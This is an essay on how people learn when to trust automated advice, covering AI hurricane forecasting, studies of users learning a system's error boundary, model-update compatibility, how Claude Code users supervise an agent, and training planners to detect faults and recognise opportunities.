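In 2025 the centre used AI-based models in its live forecasting for the first time. These models work from patterns in historical records rather than from the laws of physics. The centre's former branch chief, James Franklin, told Michigan Public (2025) that they find those patterns "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own".

A forecaster can tell from the size of a model's grid boxes that it will miss a narrow valley, but she can't easily tell which storms a model trained on history will get wrong. A reasonable guess is that it will do worst on storms unlike any in the records. Until forecasters have seen enough of those storms to check, they have to rely mainly on the model's track record.

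The centre took that approach. Its science operations officer, Wallace Hogsett, says in an interview published by the National Weather Service that the centre tested and verified the new tools with partners before using them for decisions. It then introduced them as guidance during the season, as forecasters gained experience. Forecasters may also consider how a model was made. *Exploring NWS forecasters' assessment of AI guidance trustworthiness* reports interviews with 16 forecasters about how a model's training, inputs, developers and performance affected their trust in it.

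AI models have the better record so far in forecasting hurricanes. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 they beat even the corrected consensus models, which forecasters rely on most and which blend the best physics-based models and adjust for their biases. The results for 2026 look similar. Franklin's figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) show that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had predicted Atlantic tracks more accurately than the official forecast and any other public model.

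Forecasters may have had good reason to depart from the model in 2025, even though it beat them. Some AI models weren't reliably available in time, and nobody yet knew how good they were. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) also report in the *Forecast Verification Report* for 2024 that official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every range that year, before the new models came into use. By 2026, though, forecasters had a season of results to learn from and the model was still ahead, so a forecaster who moves a track away from it now needs a reason specific to that storm.

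She still has little evidence about where the model fails. The 2025 comparison for the Atlantic covers only 11 storms, because it leaves out the first two. The centre issued 240 forecasts over the whole season, but successive forecasts for one storm share many of the same errors, so she learns less from them than she would from 240 separate cases. Many of the AI systems are also still under development, and next year's versions may fail in different places.

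### A mental model of where a system errs

The valley forecaster has learned a mental model of the system's errors, her picture of which cases it gets right and which it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the true dividing line between those cases the error boundary. She will accept a faulty recommendation if she trusts the system on a case it gets wrong, and override a sound one if she makes the opposite mistake.

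Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how people learn such a boundary. Workers had to label objects on an assembly line as defective or not, with advice from a system named Marvin. The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the task. But Marvin's errors followed a rule based on what workers could see, such as being wrong about every small circle. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost 16 cents. Workers could also press a button to get the correct label, which earned nothing. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting all its advice also earns nothing on average, so workers can make money only by learning when to accept it.

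People did learn, though often in pieces. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust it on small red circles. She then wrongly trusted it on small blue circles several times before learning to override those too. She made one more mistake on a small red circle, and combined the two lessons only after about 45 rounds. Her early rule was too narrow, but a worker who distrusts Marvin on all small objects has too broad a rule and rejects good advice about small squares.

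Workers earned more when one rule described Marvin's errors ("red squares") than when it took two ("red squares or small circles"). They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules. For a given number of features, they earned more when a single rule had more conditions, which made it more specific.

Workers also found the rule harder to learn when Marvin's errors followed it less consistently. They could still learn it when Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and right on everything else. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, they hardly improved, and only about half of their choices were the best ones.

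The payments may explain part of that last result. When Marvin is always right outside the rule, accepting advice there earns 4 cents. When Marvin is wrong 15% of the time, accepting it earns 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), with occasional losses of 16 cents. Workers then had much less to gain from learning when to trust Marvin, and a cautious person might have pressed the button anyway.

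The game probably made Marvin's failures harder to learn in one way, because colours and shapes gave workers no clue to why it failed, whereas a planner may understand why a forecast goes wrong in a heatwave. But workers learned the result of each choice at once, which probably made learning easier. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out spam, which probably raised the results. Learning is much harder for a planner whose model fails inconsistently and who finds out weeks later.

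A firm choosing between two models of similar accuracy should therefore prefer the one whose errors are easier to describe. It could even accept a slightly less accurate model if planners can reliably catch its mistakes.

### When a better model makes the team worse

A planner's knowledge of where a model can be trusted can go out of date when the model is updated. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

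Suppose, for example, that across 1,000 patients the old system makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. The doctor checks those cases herself and catches 40 of the errors, so ten get through. The new system makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, whose cases she has stopped checking, so all 20 get through. The team's errors have doubled even though the system's have fallen by more than half, because the doctor is still checking the younger patients, on whom the system no longer fails.

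Bansal and colleagues tested this in the assembly-line game. Workers played 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the first 75. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so Marvin went from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. These workers earned more. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right, and they earned less than workers whose Marvin never improved.

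The loss came from learning a new rule, and performance stabilized again as people learned it. An employer who will keep the new model for years might reasonably accept a few weeks of worse performance. But if the employer replaces the model every few months, planners' knowledge of its faults may always be out of date.

Developers can measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for each old model and 5,000 for each new one. The new models were more accurate, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Routine updates usually add less data, so they may be less disruptive than these were.

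A high score doesn't guarantee safety. In the hospital example, the old system was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of them, which gives a score of 98%. The 20 new errors do so much harm because they fall where the doctor has learned to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which the new system must be right wherever the user trusted the old one correctly. This would detect the new errors, but applying it requires knowing what each user trusts.

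Developers can train a new model with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old one got right. In the tests, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy up to a point, beyond which accuracy fell. Developers can also tell people what has changed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how a system performs on particular groups of cases, so they don't have to find out by trial and error. A note such as "now less reliable for patients over 75" would have warned the doctor on the first day.

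### How experienced users supervise AI agents

Data on the use of AI agents, which carry out a series of actions to complete a task, can show how large numbers of people learn about a system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such data on Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch on automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works.

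Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they have completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

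In Anthropic's interpretation, people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This would be a sensible response to learning where the agent fails. It also fits what a person can realistically check, since an agent may take dozens of actions after a single instruction.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. The rise in automatic approval could come from the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which people tire of reading requests. Some users may simply have found the setting. People who dislike the tool are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the start.

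The rise in interruptions also doesn't necessarily mean more supervision overall. A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad action before it happens, so she doesn't need to interrupt. Once she switches on automatic approval, interrupting becomes her main way to stop a bad action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often, which is a fair description of a rise of four percentage points.

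Harder tasks could explain the whole increase, even if users' skill did not change. Suppose a user interrupts half of the turns that are going wrong and 1% of those that are going well. If 8% of turns go wrong, she interrupts about 5% of all turns. If she moves on to harder work and 16% go wrong, she interrupts about 9%, although she is no better at noticing trouble. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks.

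Many interruptions aren't corrections. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. To measure users' skill, researchers would have to check samples of interrupted and uninterrupted turns and count how many in each were going wrong.

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring results. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. Success could be verified from the transcript, for instance through passing tests, in 15% of sessions with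 novices and 28% to 33% of sessions with people rated intermediate or higher.

In sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, novices recovered and reached a verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The comparisons account for the type of work, its estimated value, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

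Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of the agent's faults. An accountant on her first day with Claude Code can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a spreadsheet must follow. The result suggests that knowing the subject helps people direct an agent and correct its mistakes, but it doesn't show that using an agent teaches them where it fails.

The expertise ratings also aren't independent of the results. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. A session that goes well may make its user look more expert, and the same kind of model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code.

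Software is also an unusually good field for learning when an agent is wrong. A programmer can run the agent's code, often see within minutes whether it works, and go back to the earlier version if it doesn't. This is close to the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, at least for faults that a test can reveal. Someone who asks an agent to plan next year's staffing may wait months for a result, and will then see only how the chosen plan turned out. She could become as comfortable with automatic approval as the programmer while learning much less about when the agent is wrong.

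## How people are trained to detect faults in automated advice

A planner may work for years before she learns how a model fails. Her employer can speed this up by planting failures in the system she trains on. Findings on whether any training helps seem to conflict. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Yet in several experiments, people who had met a planted failure checked the system more closely afterwards. Dietrich Manzey co-wrote both the review and the reports of the experiments, so the findings don't come from opposing groups of researchers. Differences in what the trainees had practised explain most of the conflict.

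### A warning compared with a failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two kinds of training. The experiment used the simulated life-support system from the space-capsule experiments, with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, then identified the fault and listed the repair steps.

Twenty-four engineering students took part, but the results cover 23 because one didn't follow the instructions. They spent the first day learning to find and manage faults without the aid. On the second day they practised with it for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. All of them were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, it worked perfectly during practice. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them about both misses.

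The test followed the same day and lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
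| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Readings opened out of those needed to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were very small. The 80% and 18% in the second row are 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap that wide in the expected direction less than 1% of the time.

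The warning alone did little, since most students who had received only the warning overlooked the first fault that the automation missed. On the second, they did almost as well as the others. They seem to have learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training, but only after letting the capsule's air drift far outside its safe limits.

The last row is the most surprising, because about three in four students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis of the fourteenth fault even though each had already seen it miss at least two faults. During the first nine faults, the students who later caught this error had opened 89% of the readings needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis. About a fifth of those who followed it had opened all the readings they needed, so they made one of the errors described earlier that more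 checking can't prevent.

### Training for one kind of failure

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that had the opposite design. During training, the aid raised every alarm but gave some wrong diagnoses. Students who had seen these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning. But they looked at the instruments no more often than the other students when the aid reported no fault.

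In both experiments, students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had met. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail. The evidence that training did not carry over to other kinds of failure is weaker than the evidence that it worked, because an experiment with 23 people could easily miss a moderate effect. A later experiment supports the finding, though. Researchers trained 45 people on a similar simulation and tested them a week later. Those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were very prone to error when it gave a wrong diagnosis instead.

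The students had seen about 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the wrong one, so they had good reason to distrust the alarm and keep trusting the diagnoses. Lee and See count this ability to distinguish between a system's functions as part of well-judged trust. It becomes dangerous when a function that has worked so far fails for the first time. People also do not always make this distinction. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of one function spread to others.

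The experiment in which one early wrong diagnosis cut the share of students who later erred from about 20% to about 5% also fits this pattern, because the students practised on the kind of failure they later faced. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that students who had seen the early failure spent no longer on their checks than the others and opened only about five percentage points more of the necessary readings. That difference seems too small to explain the fall in errors. These students may have read what they opened more attentively, but this is a guess, because the whole experiment had only 11 errors.

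The review's claim therefore holds for warnings. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure still followed the last wrong diagnosis, so the claim also holds for training in general if "prevent" means that nobody makes the error again. But practice with the right kind of failure can make the error much rarer, at least among students tested within hours on a system with a short list of possible faults. No one has shown that the benefit lasts for a year among planners whose models can fail in ways nobody has listed.

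### What a trainee has to learn

The planted failures worked on students who had already spent hours identifying faults by hand but lacked a reason to look for wrong diagnoses. The same experience would only worry a trainee who doesn't know what a wrong diagnosis looks like.

A planner needs to know how a sound plan behaves. For example, she may expect the forecast for a promotion week to be well above those for the weeks around it. She also needs to know which information could show that a plan is wrong, such as the promotion calendar, and to be in the habit of checking it when the forecast looks ordinary. Checking the calendar will not help her if she does not know how a promotion should affect the forecast.

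In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) propose a theory in which noticing a problem depends mainly on a person's expectations. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from interviews with nurses, weather forecasters, fire commanders, naval officers and others, and added eight new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. They object to an older account by Cowan, in which small discrepancies add up until they pass a threshold and the person notices a problem. They argue that the hard part is seeing that something is a discrepancy at all.

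In one case, an experienced nurse walked past an incubator and saw that a baby's skin was mottled and its colour wrong. Its belly was slightly rounded, and a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. She immediately called a doctor, who started antibiotics. The trainee looking after the baby had seen its temperature fall over four readings and had turned up the heat in the incubator because she thought the baby was cold. The experienced nurse saw the same readings as a sign of infection.

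On this view, people detect a problem by changing their idea of what is going on, and they often can't see the warning signs until they have begun to change it. A planner who sees shampoo sales fall three weeks running may think customers have lost interest and cut the order each time. A colleague who has known stock records to be wrong would look at the same figures and ask whether there is any shampoo on the shelf.

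Expectations also let people notice what hasn't happened. A naval commander in the 1991 Gulf War received a report that a missile was heading toward him, but no other ship in the area had reported it. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, and it was. A product missing from an exception list gives a planner the same kind of clue, but only if she expected to find it there.

Klein and colleagues use "stance" to mean a person's general attitude to a situation. In half of the nursing incidents, the nurse was already alert to trouble. Skilled weather forecasters start a shift by looking for "the problem of the day", the part of the forecast most likely to go wrong, while less skilled ones just try to make the best estimate. Planners could easily do the same as the skilled forecasters by picking out the three orders they trust least each morning before approving any.

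Experience can also make faults harder to detect. People who know a subject well are better at explaining away evidence that doesn't fit, and in studies of power plants and steel mills, newcomers often saw what the original team had missed. One nurse distrusted several normal blood-sugar results because the baby was large, pale and shaking, and a laboratory test proved her right. But someone who is wrong can dismiss a correct reading in the same way, and will feel just as sure.

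The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from interviews about memorable emergencies, which are unlikely to bring up the nights when a nurse worried about a baby that was fine. Klein and colleagues treated the interviews as a source of hypotheses and did not count how often anything happened. The cases show how experts detect problems but not how many false alarms they raise.

They hypothesise that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation will be slower to see the first signs of trouble than people who have to build their own. This would fit what happened to the pilots who began with a finished route. They also cite work by Guerlain and colleagues in which the person did the work and the computer criticised it. People then handled cases that had been difficult for either the person or the computer alone. A firm could train new planners by having them make the order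 first and then having the system flag problems.

### Teaching by theory, rules or practice

Trainers at chemical plants faced this problem decades ago, because an operator may have to identify a fault from a wall of dials. In *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975), Duncan and Shepherd described a simulator for teaching this skill. They found that the information an operator sees is harder to reproduce faithfully than the actions she takes in response. The same is probably true of planning. It is easy to build a practice screen with an "override" button, but much harder to recreate the emails, stockroom visits and half-remembered phone calls that would help a planner decide whether to press it.

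Two years later, Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan compared three ways of preparing people for such a task. One group only practised, a second also learned in simple terms how the plant worked, and a third learned rules for narrowing down the cause of a fault. The groups did about equally well on faults they had practised. On new faults, the group that learned rules did best, and knowing how the plant worked gave little advantage on its own.

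Practice with planted failures seems to protect people mainly against the failures they have practised. Rules for how to search can help planners find a wider range of failures if they don't specify what to look for. For example, a planner might learn to compare each large order with the same week last year, then ask which of the model's inputs could explain the difference. This check would reveal a missing promotion, and also a delivery recorded twice, even if she had never seen a duplicate before.

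Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains that people tend not to retain theory taught in a classroom, because they understand and remember such knowledge by using it and seeing whether it worked. She adds that trainees can learn to detect faults that show in a single set of readings from still pictures of a control panel, but they need a moving simulator for faults that show only as readings change over time. Learning to recognise known faults does not prepare trainees for unknown ones, and nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. A trainer can, however, use faults that the trainee doesn't know about.

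Retailers can use their own records as a low-cost simulator for training planners. A trainer can show a planner last year's screens as they appeared on the day, ask her what she would have done, and then reveal what sold. She can get feedback on fifty weeks of decisions in an afternoon. The exercise has to include plenty of weeks in which the forecast was sound, because someone who practises only on failures will learn to flag everything. It should also show several weeks in sequence, since a fault such as slowly worsening stock records may be invisible on any single screen.

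Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is too big to control. A forecasting system that corrects its own bias every month could similarly hide that its underlying model is getting steadily worse. Planners in training should therefore see the size of the correction as well as the corrected forecast.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

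Klein and colleagues mention two exercises that might train people to find faults nobody has planted. In a "PreMortem", which Klein described in 1997, the people responsible for a plan imagine that it has already failed and explain why. The "crystal ball" technique, from Cohen and colleagues, applies the same idea to a belief. The trainee imagines that an infallible crystal ball has shown her reading of the situation to be wrong, and she has to find another explanation for the evidence. She then imagines that this explanation is wrong too, and looks for another.

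Both exercises make it easier to do what the experienced nurse did, because they start by assuming that something is wrong. A planner who is asked whether an order for 1,000 bottles is reasonable can simply answer yes. If she must explain why the shelf was empty by Thursday, she has to think of a cause, and an unrecorded promotion is one of the first that comes to mind.

Klein and colleagues say only that the exercises may improve problem detection. There is some reason for caution, because general "what if" questions were associated with the most overreliance in the comparison of prompts described earlier. Starting from a definite failure demands more of planners than asking "what if", but it might also lead to overreliance if they settle for a harmless explanation.

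The exercises also carry the opposite risk, because an imaginative planner can think of a reason for any plan to fail, even a sound one. The reason she comes up with is only something to check. If she imagines that marketing forgot to enter a promotion, she should call marketing before she raises the order. If she raises it just because the story is convincing, she may override a sound plan because of a promotion that doesn't exist.

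### Why people miss rare faults

Even a well-trained planner is looking for faults that are usually absent. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that rarity alone makes people much less accurate. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in an artificial baggage-screening task missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags held a target instead of 50%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer.

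When people expect to find nothing, they look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and want stronger evidence before they report finding something. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, both correct detections and false alarms then fall. Wanting stronger evidence is partly sensible, for the same reason that a planner with a good model needs better grounds to override it, but looking at less of the evidence is harder to defend when a miss could do serious harm.

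People miss some faults because they respond too fast. In one set of experiments, people who could correct their previous answer caught many of their own mistakes, which suggests that they had seen the target. A planner would benefit from having a few minutes to withdraw an order after approving it.

How rare each kind of fault is may matter as much as how rare faults are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the earlier example of a model with five equally common kinds of fault, each kind affects 1% of plans when 5% are faulty. After an upgrade that cuts faulty plans to 1%, each kind affects 0.2%, not far above the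 0.15% level below which players missed most items.

Reading an order differs from searching a picture, and nobody knows whether the same percentages would apply. A planner can work out that a forecast is wrong, whereas a screener has to see the knife. But both have to decide how long to keep looking when there is probably nothing to find.

### Planting faults in daily work

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with a burst of cases in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

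Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra cases through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among upright, upside-down and sideways Ls. A T was present in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T to every 250 ordinary ones raised the share of real targets that people found, about as much as a burst did. Across the two methods, people also spent about 8% longer before deciding that no T was there.

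The benefit again depended on what the researchers planted. In the second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often among the planted targets. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. Visual search and the space-capsule simulation are otherwise very different tasks, but both suggest that planting missing promotions will help a planner find them and may not help the planner find out-of-date delivery limits.

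Airport screening software inserts a false image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener as soon as she spots it. A retailer could do something similar with its planners by removing a promotion from one forecast in every 25 and waiting for the planner's decision. The system would then reveal the change and restore the real order before anything went to the supplier. The restoring step has to be very reliable, because if it fails, the supplier receives a faulty order.

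Suppose the firm with the upgraded model each year plants eight faults of each of the five kinds among the planner's 1,000 plans. She then sees each kind about ten times a year, as she did before the upgrade, with 4% more work. The firm can also use the planted faults to measure her skill. Her real work is a poorer measure because nobody knows about the real faults she missed. The estimate is still rough. If she finds 28 of the 40 planted faults, her true detection rate could be from about 55% to 85%.

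Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling planners immediately that a fault was planted should help, since they can then disregard it when judging the model. But the fourth experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. If so, planners who keep the planted faults completely separate in their minds might benefit less from them.

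### The cost in false alarms

Anything that makes faults seem more common may lead people to see them where there are none. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* notes that searches for common objects produce many more false alarms, and the bursts that Wolfe's group used did raise them. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, false alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. The tasks probably explain the difference, because a T is either there or not, while a dark shape in a suitcase is open to interpretation. An order for 1,000 bottles is also open to interpretation, so a firm should expect its planners to behave more like baggage screeners.

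Whether the extra false alarms matter depends on what happens after a planner flags a plan. In the earlier example, a planner reviews 1,000 plans, of which 50 are faulty, and flags 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. If training raises these rates to 80% and 20%, she catches ten more faults but also flags 95 more sound plans.

Suppose training leads a planner to flag ten more faulty plans, but also 95 more sound ones. If she overrides every plan she flags, and correcting a fault gains £3,000 while replacing a sound plan loses £1,000, the extra flags gain £30,000 and lose £95,000, so the training causes a net loss of £65,000. If she instead makes a £5 phone call that settles whether each flagged plan is faulty, the 105 extra calls cost £525 and correcting the ten faults still gains £30,000. Firms that train planners to look for faults should therefore also give them a quick way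 to check a suspected fault before they override the plan.

A score based only on planted faults would not show whether a planner flags too many sound plans, because she can find every planted fault by flagging every plan. Her employer also has to count the sound plans she flags.

Planting faults may not be the best use of the money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. A second planner is expensive, but could be worth it for the largest orders if she decides before seeing the model's plan or her colleague's decision.

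### Skills that fade when the model does the work

Training also wears off. Bainbridge observed that experienced operators who have spent years watching an automated process may have become inexperienced by the time they have to take over. Physical skills lose their timing, and knowledge they seldom use becomes hard to recall. They are also likely to need more skill than usual at that moment, because people take over when something has gone wrong.

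In 1983, most operators of automated plants had first run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that these plants were "riding on" skills the next generation would never have. Retailers are in a similar position today if their senior planners once forecast with a spreadsheet and their new planners have only reviewed a model's output.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors began to use AI that highlights growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards. The study was observational, and something else, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed between the two periods. If the AI caused the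 drop, then within months the doctors got worse at a skill they were still using regularly.

Planted faults keep a planner in practice at finding errors, but not at making a plan, which she has to do when she rejects the model's order and chooses her own. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that wasn't possible. She was less hopeful about making them keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. For the same reason, having a planner copy out entries from the promotion calendar may not help much unless she has to use them, for example to estimate how many extra bottles a promotion will sell.

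A planner could work by hand once a month, forecasting 20 of her products before the system shows her its figures, which would take her perhaps two hours. Her employer would learn whether her forecasts were getting worse. It would also have a record of how far off she would have been without the model, which planners usually lack.

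## How recognising an opportunity differs from detecting a fault

A planner who has learned to find faults can still approve a sound plan when a better one is available. Suppose a haulage firm's model plans a lorry's route from the warehouse to 12 shops, and on Monday the route crosses a bridge that the council has just closed for repairs. A planner who notices the closure has detected a fault.

On Tuesday the bridge is open again, and the same route will get every delivery there on time. It also passes a depot where eight pallets are waiting to go to a town near the lorry's last stop, and the lorry has room for them. A planner recognises an opportunity by noticing that collecting the pallets would cost £15 in fuel and save a separate trip costing £180.

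### What each task requires

The planner finds the closed bridge by comparing the route with something she already has, such as the council's list of closures. She can't find the depot this way, because Tuesday's route breaks no rule. She has to think of a route nobody has proposed and work out whether it is better than the one on her screen.

If a route uses 40 roads, a planner checking for closures can look up all 40 and stop. But if she looks for a better route and doesn't find one, there may still be one, so she can't tell when she has looked long enough.

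She also needs better grounds to act on the opportunity, because on Tuesday she would be giving up a plan that works, whereas on Monday almost any route over another bridge is better than the model's. Suppose the extra stop gains the firm £165 if the lorry keeps to its timetable, but loses the firm £300 if it makes the last delivery late. By the earlier rule for overrides, she should add the stop only if she is more than about 65% sure that the lorry will be on time.

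If the planner misses the closed bridge, the driver reaches the barrier and phones her. If she misses the chance to collect the depot's pallets, the lorry makes its deliveries, another lorry collects the pallets on Wednesday, and the firm records two successful trips. Planners therefore get much less feedback about missed opportunities than about missed faults. Some faults, such as a badly chosen goal, can also stay hidden for years, so the difference is one of degree. A firm could find the missed load by comparing its lorries' routes with the depot's records, but someone would first have to think of doing so.

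Checklists have the same limitation. A planner who checks "Are all the roads open?" against the council's list will catch every closure on it, but "Is there a better route?" doesn't give them anything in particular to check.

### Opportunistic planning

People do notice opportunities when they plan for themselves. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, collected 30 recordings of people thinking aloud as they planned a day of errands, and analysed one of them closely. The planner, a college graduate, had a map and was to start from a health club at 11:00 and collect his car by 5:30. He had more errands than he could expect to finish, so he sorted them into those he had to do and those he could skip, which included a gardening magazine and a toy for his dog.

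While working out a short cut to the south-east of town, he saw that it led past the newsstand. He added the magazine because "since I'm heading that way, it's only going to take a second". The pet shop was on his way to the appliance store, so he added the toy as well. A small decision about which street to take had changed what he was trying to get done that day, and in the end he fitted in every errand on the list.

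Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth explain this with a model in which many mental "specialists" do the planning. Each one responds to a particular kind of situation with a particular kind of decision. One might group errands that are close together, and another might look for short cuts. They record their decisions on a shared "blackboard", where any decision can prompt another. The decisions can concern the plan itself, the features a good plan would have, the facts of the situation, how to approach the problem or what to think about next. Planning stops when the plan is complete and meets the person's criteria.

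By that rule, a planner who receives a complete, acceptable route from a model can stop before she has looked at a single street.

The errand study is better as a source of ideas than as proof. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth chose this recording partly because it illustrated their points well, although they say it is representative. Smith and colleagues object that the errands had no significant constraints and that nobody had to carry out the plans. The first objection is a little unfair, because this planner had film times and a deadline to meet. The second is more serious, because people often change their plans once they start carrying them out. The planner also missed things. He had settled on the vet as his nearest stop until the experimenter pointed out that a restaurant and a flower shop were nearer.

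His opportunities were easier to recognise than the depot because they were all already on his list. Hammond (1989), in *Opportunistic Memory*, built a model of planning around this kind of preparation. A planner who can't meet a goal yet thinks about when a chance might arise and stores the goal in memory. When such a chance comes up, the planner remembers the goal and decides whether to add it to the plan. One of Hammond's examples was TRUCKER, a system for scheduling routes.

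A firm can write a checklist for some opportunities. If a planner's screen listed every load waiting for a lorry, checking those loads could be an item on the checklist. But the list would cover only needs that somebody had already identified, and she would still have to see which of them a particular route could meet. Brand and Birnbaum (1990), in *Noticing Opportunities in a Rich Environment*, describe this as a talent for noticing when the world meets the conditions for a plan.

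### Leverage points

Even with a list, the planner has too many possibilities to examine. Suppose 30 loads are waiting around the region. If the lorry keeps its 12 stops in order, it could collect and deliver any one load in 91 ways, which makes 2,730 possible routes.

Klein and Wolf (1998), in *The Role of Leverage Points in Option Generation*, suggest that people construct options from leverage points, which are places where a small effort can make a critical difference. They object to theories in which a person finds options by searching through all the possible combinations. On Tuesday the leverage point is the empty space in the lorry. A planner who notices it only has to consider which loads near the route would fill it. Klein and Wolf offer this account as a hypothesis, and suggest that people find leverage points through experience.

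A computer can score 2,730 routes almost instantly, so it doesn't need a leverage point once the waiting loads are in its data. When a planner has noticed this kind of opportunity a few times, her firm should add the loads to the model and let it find the other opportunities like it. She still has an advantage with leverage points that nobody has recorded. If the route is long only because one shop won't take deliveries before ten o'clock, she might phone the manager and learn that he would take them at eight.

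Leverage points also matter after a planner has found a fault. Once she knows that the bridge is closed, she still has to find another route for the lorry. Recognising an opportunity and detecting a fault differ most in what makes her start looking.

### What experienced entrepreneurs look for

Much of the research on recognising opportunities is about entrepreneurs, who usually don't start from a model's plan. Baron (2006) argues in *Opportunity Recognition as Pattern Recognition* that entrepreneurs "connect the dots" between seemingly unrelated events or trends and see in them the pattern of a new product or service.

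In the same year, Baron and a colleague compared what first-time and repeat entrepreneurs thought a business opportunity was. The repeat entrepreneurs had a clearer and more detailed idea, and were more concerned with what it takes to start and run a business, such as whether it would bring in more cash than it used. New and experienced planners may differ in a similar way. Both might notice the pallets, but the experienced planner would also ask whether the driver has enough hours left and whether anyone will be there to unload.

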